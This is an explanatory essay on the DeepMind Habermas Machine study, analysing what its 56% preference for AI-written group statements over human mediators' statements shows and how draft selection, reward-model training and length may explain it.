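# Why participants preferred AI-written group statements to those of human mediators

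## The trial and its result

Group deliberation means talking a shared question through before deciding it. Members of a jury, committee or school board exchange opinions and reasons, and some may change their minds. The most formal version is the citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected citizens discuss a public issue. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies in making national policy. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and they only work with a limited number of people. Some members talk more than others, some overstate their views to gain leverage, and some keep quiet about opinions that others might dislike.

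*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes an AI system, built at Google DeepMind, that takes the written opinions of a small group and drafts a statement the whole group might accept. In one experiment, UK residents compared the system's drafts with drafts by a member of their own group, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

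AI may mediate better than people do, but that figure does not prove it, because the two texts differed in more than whether a person or an AI wrote them. The system picked its draft from a larger set, its drafts ran longer, and the human writers were amateurs working for a bonus. Differences like these are called confounds, because they could produce the preference by themselves. Weighing them requires knowing what the participants did, what the researchers asked them, and how large the preference was.

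### Group statements and caucus mediation

A group statement is a short text meant to express a position that all members of a discussion group can accept. It does not report a vote or bind anyone. Suppose five people discuss whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16, and three are in favour. The other two would reject a statement that simply endorsed the change. All five might accept one that welcomed young people's interest in politics, acknowledged the group's disagreement over the right age, and asked for better civic education, but this would leave the question open.

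The researchers call the aim "common ground". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2025 essay by members of the same team and other colleagues, traces the term to linguistics, where it means the propositions that speakers accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they personally believe them. By that definition, a person can accept a group statement without agreeing with every word. The statements in the trial declared shared views and were written in the first person plural. A group statement could also record what the members agree and disagree on, and the essay counts that as common ground too.

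In caucus mediation, an established technique, the mediator hears each party privately and then proposes a text or settlement designed to be acceptable to all of them. The parties need not face each other, so they can speak frankly and nobody can dominate the discussion. Tessler and colleagues based their whole procedure on this model. Group members typed their opinions separately and did not reply to one another.

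The AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, a system of two language models named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. One model writes candidate group statements from the members' opinions. The other predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a simulated election based on those predictions picks the statement the group sees.

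### One round of the trial

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six. They randomly chose one member of each group as the human mediator, who wrote a group statement to compete with the AI's. The other five gave their opinions and judged the resulting statements. Each session had four rounds.

Each round opened with a question on British public policy, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. The questions came from a pool of about 5,500. To build it, the researchers wrote 175 examples, used a language model to generate 10,000 candidates from them, and reviewed the candidates for safety, clarity and the likelihood that people would disagree about them.

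Under the project's standard procedure, participants had five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words. The Habermas Machine and the human mediator then each wrote one group statement, and the participants saw both.

Participants ranked the two statements by how much they agreed with each. They rated their endorsement of each statement by answering "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They also rated each statement's quality, meaning how well it argued its case, regardless of their own view of that case.

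In this trial, participants chose between one statement from the system and one from the human mediator. In the project's other experiments, they normally chose among several machine-written statements. *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer based on the article and its supplement, gives the number as four.

The researchers also dropped the critique phase from the human-mediator trial. In the main experiments, participants read the winning first statement and wrote down what was wrong with it. The system used these critiques to draft revised statements, and the group ranked again. The human-mediator trial compared only first statements.

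That limit matters because revision made a considerable difference elsewhere in the project. In three separate cohorts, participants who chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised statement took the revised one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. The researchers tested a further 245 people in 50 groups to see whether people favour a revised text simply because they have put work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the statements they then judged came from a version of the system that had not received them. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher.

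So the Habermas Machine's revised statements beat its own first statements by a wider margin than its first statements beat the humans'. The percentages come from different groups doing slightly different tasks, so the exact gap should be treated with caution. The trial also didn't let either side revise its statements in response to critiques. A human mediator given five written critiques might have improved as much as the AI did, or more, so these figures don't show that the trial understated the AI's advantage.

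### Preference, endorsement and quality

The 56% comes from participants' rankings. Each ranking had only two statements, so it amounted to a choice between them. The paired preference is the share of rankings that put one statement above the other, which was 56% for the AI's statement and 44% for the human mediator's.

In a group of five, an average of 2.8 members ranked the AI's statement first and 2.2 ranked the human mediator's first. On each question, about 0.3 more members per group chose the AI's statement than the 2.5 expected from an even split.

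Tessler and colleagues do not report in the main text how often each group as a whole preferred the AI's statement. If each member independently had a 56% chance of favouring the AI, it would win a majority in about 61% of five-person groups. But the choices were surely not independent, since all five members read the same two texts, and a poor statement would tend to lose all their votes together. The human mediators won some rounds, which the researchers examined in a separate exploratory analysis.

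Besides the raw percentage, Tessler and colleagues report a model-based estimate of the probability that a participant prefers the AI's statement, which is 0.575 with an interval from 0.535 to 0.614. They used a model because the rankings are clustered. Each participant ranked four pairs of statements, all members of a group ranked the same pairs, and one human mediator wrote all four of a group's human statements. A test that treated every ranking as independent would overstate the amount of evidence. The mixed-effects logistic regression they used estimates the overall preference while allowing such clusters to differ.

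The raw figure of 0.56 and the model's figure of 0.575 differ because they measure slightly different things. The raw figure averages over all the rankings, while the model's figure describes a typical case. When cases vary a lot, averaging pulls the overall percentage towards one half. In an invented example, the typical group prefers the AI's statement with probability 0.575. Half of the groups lean further towards the AI and prefer its statement 79% of the time. The other half lean equally far the other way on the model's scale and prefer it 33% of the time. The average over all the groups is then 56%. The main text does not break the result down by group, so the true spread could be narrower or wider than in this example.

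The interval runs from 0.535 to 0.614. Its lower end is clearly above one half, and the probability of a result this strong arising by chance if there were no preference is below 0.001, so the preference is very unlikely to be noise. On the evidence of this trial, people can tell the difference between the two kinds of group statement and favour the AI-written ones, but even the upper end of the interval is well short of an overwhelming preference.

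Participants also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly than the human mediators' (odds ratio 1.36) and rated them higher for quality (odds ratio 1.54).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If half of the endorsement ratings for human statements are "agree" or better, the odds of such a rating are 1. An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds for the AI's statements are 1.36 times as high, so about 58% of their ratings (1.36 / 2.36) would be "agree" or better. Similarly, if half of the human statements' ratings reach a given point on the quality scale, the odds ratio of 1.54 for quality means that about 61% of the AI statements' ratings would reach it.

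The starting figure of one half is only an illustration. The researchers used ordinal regression, which suits rating scales because it does not assume that the step from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" is the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". In its standard form, the model applies a single odds ratio at every point on the scale. That ratio translates into different percentages at different points, depending on what share of the human statements' ratings reach each point.

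| Share of human statements' ratings that reach a given point | AI's share, endorsement (odds ratio 1.36) | AI's share, quality (odds ratio 1.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 28% |
| 50% | 58% | 61% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% |

An odds ratio of 1.36 means that the odds of endorsing the AI's statement were 36% higher, not the probability. In the middle row of the table, the probability rises from 50% to 58%, an increase of eight percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. In the bottom row it rises by four points. The uncertainty ranges calculated from the published standard errors are roughly 1.2 to 1.6 for endorsement and 1.3 to 1.8 for quality.

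The ranking and the endorsement rating both measured agreement, so participants "preferred" the AI's statement in the sense that they agreed with it more. They were not asked which statement was better mediation, which represented the group more faithfully, or which they would be content to see adopted in the group's name. Agreement is a slightly awkward measure of common ground, because a person may accept a statement as common ground without personally agreeing with it.

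The AI's estimated lead was larger for quality, the rating closest to a judgement of the writing itself, than for endorsement. The ranges for the two ratios overlap, so the trial does not establish that the lead in quality is actually larger. Still, this pattern would be expected if the AI's advantage came partly from how its statements argued, and not only from the positions they took.

The result is best described as a modest preference for the AI's statements, since 44% of the choices went the other way. The explainer *Habermas Machine* says the system "slightly outperforms" human mediators at writing statements that participants prefer. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, written by members of the team, describes human mediators as "competitive with the AI" in groups of up to five, and bases the case for AI mediation largely on groups too big for a person to handle. The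 researchers' summary printed with the article uses stronger wording than the numbers support, saying that group members "consistently preferred" the AI's statements.

### Two misreadings of the 56%

Participants preferred the AI statements in 56% of comparisons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), a paper on a related system, misreports this as a share of people when it states that "More than 56% of participants preferred AI statements".

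The difference would not matter if each participant had made a single choice, but each took part in up to four rounds. Suppose 100 people each rank four pairs of statements, and 224 of the 400 rankings (56%) favour the AI. The number of people who favour the AI in most of their rounds could be as low as 12, if those 12 choose it every time and the other 88 split two against two. It could be as high as 74, if nearly all of them choose the AI in three rounds out of four. The published percentage therefore fits a population in which most people have no leaning, and also one in which a large majority leans slightly towards the AI. In the first case, a future group's preference would depend mainly on the particular pair of texts, and in the second, more on a general taste for the way the AI writes.

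The other misreading overstates how many people were behind the comparison with human mediators. That comparison is based on 439 participants, fewer than 8% of the 5,734 in the whole project. Tessler and colleagues invite the misreading in their abstract, where the sentence reporting the preference for AI-generated statements begins "Participants (N = 5734)". Zaghouani ties the preference to evaluations with over 5,700 participants. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary for health communicators, correctly gives the 56% as a share of cases, but the only total it gives for the experiments is 5,734.

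Only one of the seven experiments that the researchers ran to evaluate the Habermas Machine compared it with human mediators. Of the other participants, nearly 2,500 supplied the data on which the researchers trained the system, 1,692 tested versions of it against each other in the main experiments, and 372 read one another's opinions without a mediator.

The 439 participants include the mediators, whose job was to write statements, not judge them. Seventy-five full groups of six would make 450 people, so a few groups must have been incomplete. If every group had one mediator, about 364 people compared the statements, producing at most about 1,450 rankings over four rounds. That is a respectable number for detecting a preference of this size. The sample of human writing is smaller, with at most 300 statements by 75 people. How far the result extends to other human writers depends on those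 75, not on the thousands who took part elsewhere in the project.

The researchers repeated their main procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to mirror the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. That procedure included no human mediators, so the assembly's members never chose between an AI's statement and a person's. The researchers did replicate the high endorsement of the system's statements, the preference for revised statements over first ones, and the movement of opinion within groups. The Harvard summary obscures this difference by listing the 56% among several findings and then adding that the results held in the assembly as well. The preference over human mediators comes from a convenience sample of people available on a crowdsourcing platform. Tessler and colleagues report similar results after reweighting their convenience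 samples to correct for demographic imbalance, which offers some reassurance, though reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured.

### What participants knew about the authors

People may judge a text differently when they believe that a machine wrote it. Psychologists have documented algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms' output even when it is demonstrably better than human work, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may object on principle to a computer generating political ideas. If participants in the trial knew which statement the AI wrote, the 56% would reflect their opinion of AI as well as their opinion of the texts. Aversion would lower the figure, while curiosity or an assumption that a machine is impartial would raise it.

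Tessler and colleagues report that, in the project's general procedure, they made participants aware that an algorithm generated the group statements. That procedure cannot apply unchanged to this trial, in which a person wrote half of the statements. The researchers do not state in the main text what participants in this trial heard about authorship, but refer readers to the supplementary materials for the full instructions. They registered the sample size, exclusion rules and main analyses with the Open Science Framework, a public archive of research plans, under a title that ends "Human Consensus Writer eval". "Consensus writer" describes the human role more exactly than "mediator".

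According to the news report *AI could help people find common ground during deliberations*, reprinted by mediate.com, Google DeepMind did not explicitly tell the people who compared the two kinds of statement that an AI would be writing any of them. The consent form indicated that algorithms would be involved. This is a journalist's paraphrase, not the wording of the instructions, and it does not establish whether the two statements were labelled or whether the participants knew that a fellow participant was writing on the group's behalf.

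Some participants may have guessed which statement was written by AI. The researchers collected their data between January and August 2023, when chatbots were already in wide public use, and a participant who had seen algorithms mentioned on the consent form might well have wondered whether AI wrote the smoother of the two texts. A correct guess would bring attitudes to AI back into the judgement, and the published percentages don't show whether this would favour the AI statements or count against them.

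If the news report is accurate, though, the 56% is less likely to reflect participants' attitudes to AI. They would not have been told about an AI author, so they would have had little reason to favour a statement, or mark it down, because an AI wrote it. Most of what drew them to the Habermas Machine's statements would have to be in the statements themselves.

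## How the AI's statements were selected for approval

Every statement participants saw from the Habermas Machine had already beaten fifteen other drafts in the simulated election, while the human mediator submitted one text. Because of that difference, participants could prefer the AI's statements even if its drafts were, on average, no better than a person's.

### From five opinions to one statement

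Both of the system's models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The larger one, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), writes drafts based on the question and the members' opinions. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same input produces different drafts each time. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) describe a predecessor of the system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. For that system, they also shuffled the order of the opinions before each draft to get more variety.

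The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalized reward model. It takes the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and produces a number, the reward, which is higher the more that member is likely to agree with the draft. With five members and sixteen drafts, it makes 80 predictions for each statement. Each prediction is about one member's agreement, not whether the draft is fair to the group.

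Tessler and colleagues trained the reward model to fit the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into the chance of winning a comparison:

P(member prefers draft i to draft j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

Here r_i and r_j are the rewards of the two drafts for that member, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Two drafts with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A draft one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one two points ahead has an 88% chance.

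Sorting the drafts by reward gives a predicted ranking for each member. The simulated election then combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates in pairs.

### A worked election

Suppose three people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system has written three drafts. The rewards below are invented.

| Member | Draft A: lower the age | Draft B: keep it at 18 | Draft C: improve civic education, leave the age open | Predicted ranking |
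|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | A, C, B |
| Ben | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B, C, A |
| Carol | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | C, A, B |

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls a table like this, with one score for each person and statement, a "will matrix".

Each draft is one member's first choice, so a vote on first choices would end in a three-way tie. When the drafts are compared in pairs, draft C beats each of the others by two votes to one. Ben and Carol prefer it to draft A, and Asha and Carol prefer it to draft B. The Schulze method always elects a candidate that beats every other in pairs, so draft C wins.

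Sometimes no candidate beats every other one head to head, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Nine people might prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, counting each chain as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, and C's direct win over A has a strength of only 5, so A finishes above C and wins.

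Bakker and colleagues' earlier system mostly averaged the predicted scores and picked the draft with the highest average, instead of holding an election. In the example, that would be draft A, with an average of 1.0 against 0.83 for draft C, because Asha likes it so much. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives two reasons to prefer rankings. Averaging assumes that the strength of one person's liking can be weighed directly against another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. However, rankings discard the model's confidence in each preference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Asha has an 88% chance of preferring A to C, while Carol has only a 62% chance of preferring C to A, but each counts as one vote.

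Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that is "independent of clones", meaning that identical candidates cannot split the vote and let a rival win. This is a sensible precaution when one model writes all sixteen drafts from the same opinions. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the guarantee covers only exact clones, which every voter treats alike, so drafts that are merely similar can still affect the outcome. They also object that the rule lets even a slight majority override a minority. They prefer a rule that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Under it, 30% of the members could block a draft if they all ranked the same 70% of the alternatives above it.

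Chooi and colleagues' objection concerns common ground, but it also affects how to interpret the 56%, which is a share of individual rankings. If three members of a group prefer a statement and two strongly dislike it, the statement wins 60% of that group's rankings. A majoritarian rule suits this scoring because it is designed to pick the draft that more than half the members would rank above each alternative. A system built to their standard might produce statements that fewer people object to but that win fewer comparisons.

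### Trained on what the trial measured

The researchers fine-tuned both models, training them further on examples of the task. The examples came from 2,473 UK participants in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions in total. They wrote opinions and read, ranked and rated machine-written group statements, much as the participants in the trial later did.

Participants' quality ratings determined which of the system's earlier statements the writing model learned from. According to *Habermas Machine*, the researchers kept statements with an average rating above 5 on the seven-point scale and repeated the process in three rounds, with roughly 5,000 examples in each. So approval shaped the text both in training, when the model learned to write more like the highly rated statements, and each time the system chose among sixteen drafts.

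Bakker and colleagues had considered using texts by expert human writers instead, but were wary because a model trained on demonstrations can copy the weak ones as well as the good ones.

The researchers trained the reward model on the participants' rankings. Ranking four statements amounts to making six paired choices, and the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to such choices. As a secondary task, they also trained the model to predict quality ratings reduced to two levels.

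The trial also used rankings and quality ratings to compare the system with human mediators. The reward model had been trained to predict how people like the participants would rank statements by agreement, and the 56% is a share of rankings of that kind. Training on such rankings is a legitimate way to produce statements that people approve of. The researchers count the training participants separately from those in the evaluations, and they held 12 topics out of the fine-tuning to check that the system could handle unfamiliar subjects.

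The AI and the human mediators came to the task with very different preparation. The mediators had the same goal, since they earned a bonus for statements the group preferred, and they had instructions on how to write them. But Tessler and colleagues describe nothing for the mediators like the thousands of earlier rankings the AI had. A mediator may well have chosen among several wordings, which is also a kind of selection, but had no way to check them against a forecast of each member's response.

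### How much selection alone could do

A simple calculation shows that a preference of this size requires little forecasting skill. Suppose a reader's liking for a text can be measured on a single scale, and that human and AI drafts are normally distributed on it with the same average and standard deviation. The reader would then prefer a random AI draft to a random human draft half the time.

The best of sixteen draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the system could predict the reader's preferences perfectly and always returned the best of its sixteen drafts, that draft would beat the human text 94% of the time, because all seventeen texts come from the same distribution and the human's has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best.

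The system's predictions are imperfect, so suppose their correlation with the reader's true liking is only 0.15, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. Given two drafts, the system would pick the one the reader prefers about 55% of the time. The draft it selects from sixteen would average 0.15 × 1.77, or about 0.27, standard deviations above the mean in the reader's liking. The difference in liking between two independent texts has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so with an average lead of 0.27 the selected draft would win about 57% of comparisons.

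| Correlation between prediction and true liking | Share of comparisons won by the best of 16 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 57% |
| 0.30 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 74% |
| 1 | 94% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate from the trial. The correlation of 0.15 is invented and happens to give a result close to the trial's. The other assumptions could easily be wrong. Sixteen drafts by one model, all based on the same opinions, probably resemble each other more than texts by sixteen people would. If they varied only half as much as the human texts, the 57% would fall to about 55%. The AI's drafts might also be worse than the human texts on average. If they were 0.2 standard deviations worse, the selected draft would still reach 57% with a correlation of about 0.26. A result like the trial's is therefore compatible with an AI that writes slightly better than the human mediators, equally well, or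 slightly worse.

Changing the number of drafts has a modest effect. With the correlation fixed at 0.15, choosing from four drafts instead of sixteen lowers the figure from 57% to about 54%, and choosing from thirty-two raises it to 59%.

More drafts also don't help if the prediction used to choose among them is unrelated to the measure of success. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), which examines other ways of generating such statements, scores them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, with lower scores being better. As the number of drafts rose from 1 to 50, the Habermas Machine's score in one evaluation went from 15.54 to 15.55, with ups and downs in between. A plain best-of-N procedure, which also picks one draft out of many, improved from 18.59 to 7.43. No people judged these statements, so the scores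 don't measure which ones a group would prefer, but they do show that more drafts alone don't guarantee a better result. In the trial with human mediators, the selection had a better chance of working because the reward model had been fitted to the same kind of ranking that decided the result.

The predecessor system offers more direct evidence. Bakker and colleagues had people rate single drafts by a fine-tuned model and statements selected from sixteen of its drafts. Selection raised agreement, with an odds ratio of about 1.13. On topics absent from the training data, the ratio was about 1.30, according to the appendix of *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). In the later trial, the corresponding ratio for the AI's lead over the human mediators was 1.36. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in their training data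 and in how they combine the predictions, and all three ratios are uncertain. Taken at face value, it suggests that selection could account for a good part of the AI's lead in endorsement, though probably not all of it.

### What happened when the researchers removed parts

An ablation is a test in which researchers remove part of a system to see how much it contributed. Tessler and colleagues ran theirs in the project's main experiments, over 1,047 rounds of deliberation. *Habermas Machine* lists four versions:

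- the full system, with the fine-tuned writing model and the simulated election
- the fine-tuned writing model without the election
- the original Chinchilla model with the election
- the original Chinchilla model without the election.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports the team's conclusion that the simulated election, meaning the reward model and the voting rule together, was the part "most responsible" for statements that the groups endorsed highly. If that is right, choosing well among the drafts contributed more to the high endorsement than fine-tuning the model that wrote them.

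The main text of the *Science* article explains the purpose of the ablations but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much larger the election's effect was. In the predecessor, however, fine-tuning the writing model made a bigger difference than selection did, so which part matters more may depend on the version of the system and on how well each part was trained.

Removing the election removes both the predictions and the rule that combines them. Bakker and colleagues tried several ways of combining predicted scores, from averaging them to using only the least satisfied member's score, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. They did not test the Schulze method, but their finding suggests that the predictions matter more than the exact rule.

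*Habermas Machine* reproduces an example from the supplementary materials in which versions of the system competed to write a statement for a group discussing whether voting should be compulsory. The full system's statement won the first vote. It leaned against compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, a compromise that no member had suggested. After the members wrote critiques, the winning revision came from the version without the election, although the revised statements were all very similar. This is only one group, but it illustrates that the predicted favourite and the actual favourite can differ.

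The ablations compared versions of the AI with one another, and the human-mediator trial used the full system. There is therefore good reason to think that selection helped the AI's statements, but no measurement of how unselected statements would have done against the human mediators'. Testing a single unselected AI draft against a human mediator's text would have been the most useful ablation for interpreting the 56%.

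### The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro

Tessler and colleagues also report that their fine-tuned model was "more performant" than a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model. In a discussion of group statements, this sounds as though people had read statements by both and preferred the Habermas Machine's.

*Habermas Machine*, which draws on the supplementary materials, describes a narrower test. The researchers compared how well Gemini and the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model predicted people's rankings of existing statements. Gemini received the question and a person's opinion. In one method, the researchers calculated the average probability Gemini assigned to the wording of each statement and treated the more probable statements as the preferred ones. In the other, they gave Gemini all the statements and asked for a ranking. They scored the predictions for individuals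 and, after a simulated election, for whole groups. In every case, Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the reward model.

The method based on probable wording was meant as a substitute for testing Gemini as a writer. The explainer's author finds it a strange substitute and isn't surprised that it failed, since a model can assign a low probability to another system's statement and still write a good one itself.

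The test supports the view that training on this audience mattered, since a small model that had learned from thousands of rankings predicted people's preferences better than a much larger one working from general knowledge. Human mediators also had to rely on general knowledge, so they may have been at a similar disadvantage, but the main text reports no test of how well they could predict their group's rankings. The test doesn't show that the Habermas Machine writes better group statements than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it is even weaker evidence about the far more capable models released since.

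### Unfair advantage or part of the method

The selection arguably made the comparison unfair. Almost any writer would do better with sixteen attempts and a reasonably good prediction of how readers would react. A human mediator with the same help would presumably have been preferred more often, so the AI's lead may have little to do with how well it writes.

However, the selection is an essential part of the Habermas Machine. In a later essay, the team names the simulated election as part of what separates the system from an ordinary chatbot, and a trial without it would have tested a different system. The system also got no extra information from the group during the round, because it predicted the election result and no participant voted on the sixteen drafts. Software can also write and compare sixteen drafts in seconds, which a person in a timed session can't do. A group deciding whether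 to use the system would get that benefit, so it would be odd to handicap the system for it.

These positions address different questions. The first is whether a group prefers the statement this system returns to one written by a fellow participant. Selection belongs in that comparison, and the 56% is good evidence of a modest preference for the system's statement. The second is whether a language model is better than a person at putting a group's shared view into words. The 56% is weak evidence on that question because the trial can't separate the effect of selection from that of the writing. Claims that AI is the better mediator tend to rely on an answer to the second question.

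An experiment could separate the effects of writing and selection, because the same selection method can be used with different writers. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later system that still elects one statement by the Schulze method, but the candidates come from AI agents representing the participants instead of a central model. Every agent then ranks all the candidates. In a test with human writers, several mediators could each write a statement for the same group, and the Habermas Machine's reward model and voting rule could choose among them, so that the human statements were selected in the same way as the AI's. If participants still preferred the AI's statements, that preference would be much harder to attribute to selection.

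## Length, clarity and polish

The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 125.9 words (95% confidence interval 121.4 to 130.1), about 20% longer than the human mediators' average of 105 (100.2 to 108.5). People often prefer the longer of two texts, so Tessler and colleagues tried to get the human mediators to write more. They refined their methods for doing this over several pilot tests and ran further tests to check that the mediators complied. Without that effort, the difference would probably have been larger.

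Twenty-one words is about one sentence. Five opinions of average length total about 325 words, so whoever wrote the group statement had to leave out most of what members wrote. An extra sentence could include a point a member cared about or be filler.

Length affected participants' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings. Tessler and colleagues report that participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after controlling for length. In the main text, they give no length-controlled result for the quality ratings or for the rankings, which produced the 56% figure. They refer readers to the supplementary materials for the analysis.

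This is a little surprising, because elsewhere in the article the researchers do report that participants' preference in the rankings for revised statements over first ones remained significant after a control for length. The AI's lead over the human mediators in rankings may well have held up under the same control, since the ranking and the endorsement question both asked about agreement. But quoting the 56% as if the researchers had ruled out length goes further than the main text does. The researchers have published their human feedback data, so others can run the check.

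### Comparing statements of equal length

Controlling for length means estimating what the result would have been if the two statements had been equally long. For a choice between two statements, a simple logistic model can do this:

log-odds(AI preferred) = a + b × (words in AI's statement − words in human's statement)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so an even split has log-odds of 0. The coefficient b is the amount each extra word adds to the log-odds. When the two statements are the same length, the second term is zero, so the intercept, a, gives the preference at equal length.

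Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a more elaborate version for a leaderboard on which a language model judges chatbots' answers. Their statistical model has terms for which chatbot wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the rival answer, and how hard the instruction is. After fitting it, they set the length term to zero and recalculated each chatbot's share of wins. They also let the effect of length level off, assuming that a large difference matters less per word than a small one.

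Suppose, as an illustration, that ten extra words add 0.05 to the log-odds of a statement being preferred. A preference of 56% has log-odds of 0.241. An extra 21 words would account for 0.105 of that, or a little under half of the AI's lead. The remaining 0.136 corresponds to a preference of about 53%. The table repeats the calculation for other invented effects, assuming that every pair of statements has the average difference in length.

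| Added to the log-odds by ten extra words | AI's share at equal length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.025 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 51% |
| 0.15 | 48% |

The lead would disappear if ten extra words added about 0.115 to the log-odds of a statement being preferred. Two otherwise equal statements that differed by ten words would then split the vote roughly 53 to 47, so a mild preference for length could produce the whole 56%. The length-controlled endorsement result is evidence that length was not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the ranking lead would remain after controlling for length.

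Research on chatbots gives some idea of how much length matters to readers. Tessler and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Goyal and colleagues investigated correlations with length in language models trained on human feedback. Researchers have since measured how length correlates with preference in several large sets of human judgements, and the correlation is usually modest.

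*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of multilingual answers, compared the choices of people and language models. Both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more so. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, the language models chose it about 60% of the time. If that figure is a rough guide to the human judges as well, ten extra words added between 0.04 and 0.10 to the log-odds of the longer answer being chosen. The 0.05 in the illustration is therefore plausible.

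*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. A length advantage of one standard deviation was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, after accounting for formatting, vocabulary, sentence structure and the model that wrote each answer. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 52%.

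People also tended to prefer longer answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another dataset of chatbot answers. Preferred answers were 8.7% longer than rejected ones on general questions, 19.4% longer on coding and 3.6% longer in the multilingual part of the data. These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 20% difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators', because that figure compares texts by who wrote them, not by which ones people preferred.

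None of these figures isolates the effect of length. The HelpSteer3 researchers suggest that people may prefer longer answers because they think those answers contain more relevant information, which must sometimes be true. The texts were also answers to a user's request, while a group statement has to speak for the person reading it. Readers can skip an extra paragraph in a chatbot's answer, but group members may object to an extra claim in a group statement, so length could carry more risk there.

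### When the extra words have content

As an invented example, the AI's statement for the group discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16 might differ from the human mediator's by one 21-word sentence. That sentence could be "This is a complex and important issue, and it is right that we consider it carefully from all sides before deciding." It could also be "We also recognise that some of us worry that parents or teachers could pressure sixteen-year-olds into voting the way they want."

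The first sentence could go into a statement on any topic. The second states a worry that some members hold, and they might reject the shorter statement because it leaves that worry out. A word count does not distinguish between the two sentences. If those members prefer the longer statement because of the second sentence, controlling for length attributes their preference to the number of words and removes it from the AI's lead, even though a mediator is supposed to include that worry.

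Authorship affects preference partly through length, because the AI writes more and members like what the extra words contain. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, a term unrelated to the human mediators discussed here. Removing the effect of length shows how the statements would compare if they were equally long but otherwise unchanged. Nobody may ever write such statements, since cutting a sentence usually removes some of what it expressed.

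Whether to remove the effect of length depends on the purpose. Dubois and colleagues had good reason to remove it, because they wanted a language model's judgements to be more like people's, and developers could exploit that model. One chatbot won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. With length controlled, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Controlling for length also seems to have brought the ranking of chatbots closer to one based on human votes. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of conventional significance.

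The judges in the trial with human mediators were already people. Zilinskas and colleagues also relied on human judges, in their case French voters, and they are much more cautious. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They warn that a longer answer may be more complete, and recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. It would make sense to report the 56% figure both ways too.

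Controlling for length can also mislead if the analysis has no measure of effort. A human mediator who puts more effort into a statement probably writes more words and better ones. The model then attributes the benefit of the better words to length as well, so b is too large and the adjustment removes too much of the AI's advantage. Dubois and colleagues addressed an extreme form of this problem. A developer could cut off its chatbot's bad answers, so that they were always short and the model attributed their poor results to length. The researchers added a mild penalty on the length term so that the model would attribute poor results to the chatbot first.

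Adjusting for length also requires both long and short texts from each kind of author. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length-controlled figures can be badly wrong if a model's answers are all long or all short, because the data then contain no comparison at other lengths. The trial probably doesn't have this problem. If the published intervals come from about 300 statements on each side and treat them as independent, the standard deviation of length is a little under 40 words for both kinds of author. On those assumptions, the human mediator's statement was longer in about a third of the pairs, which provides plenty of comparisons in which length favoured the human.

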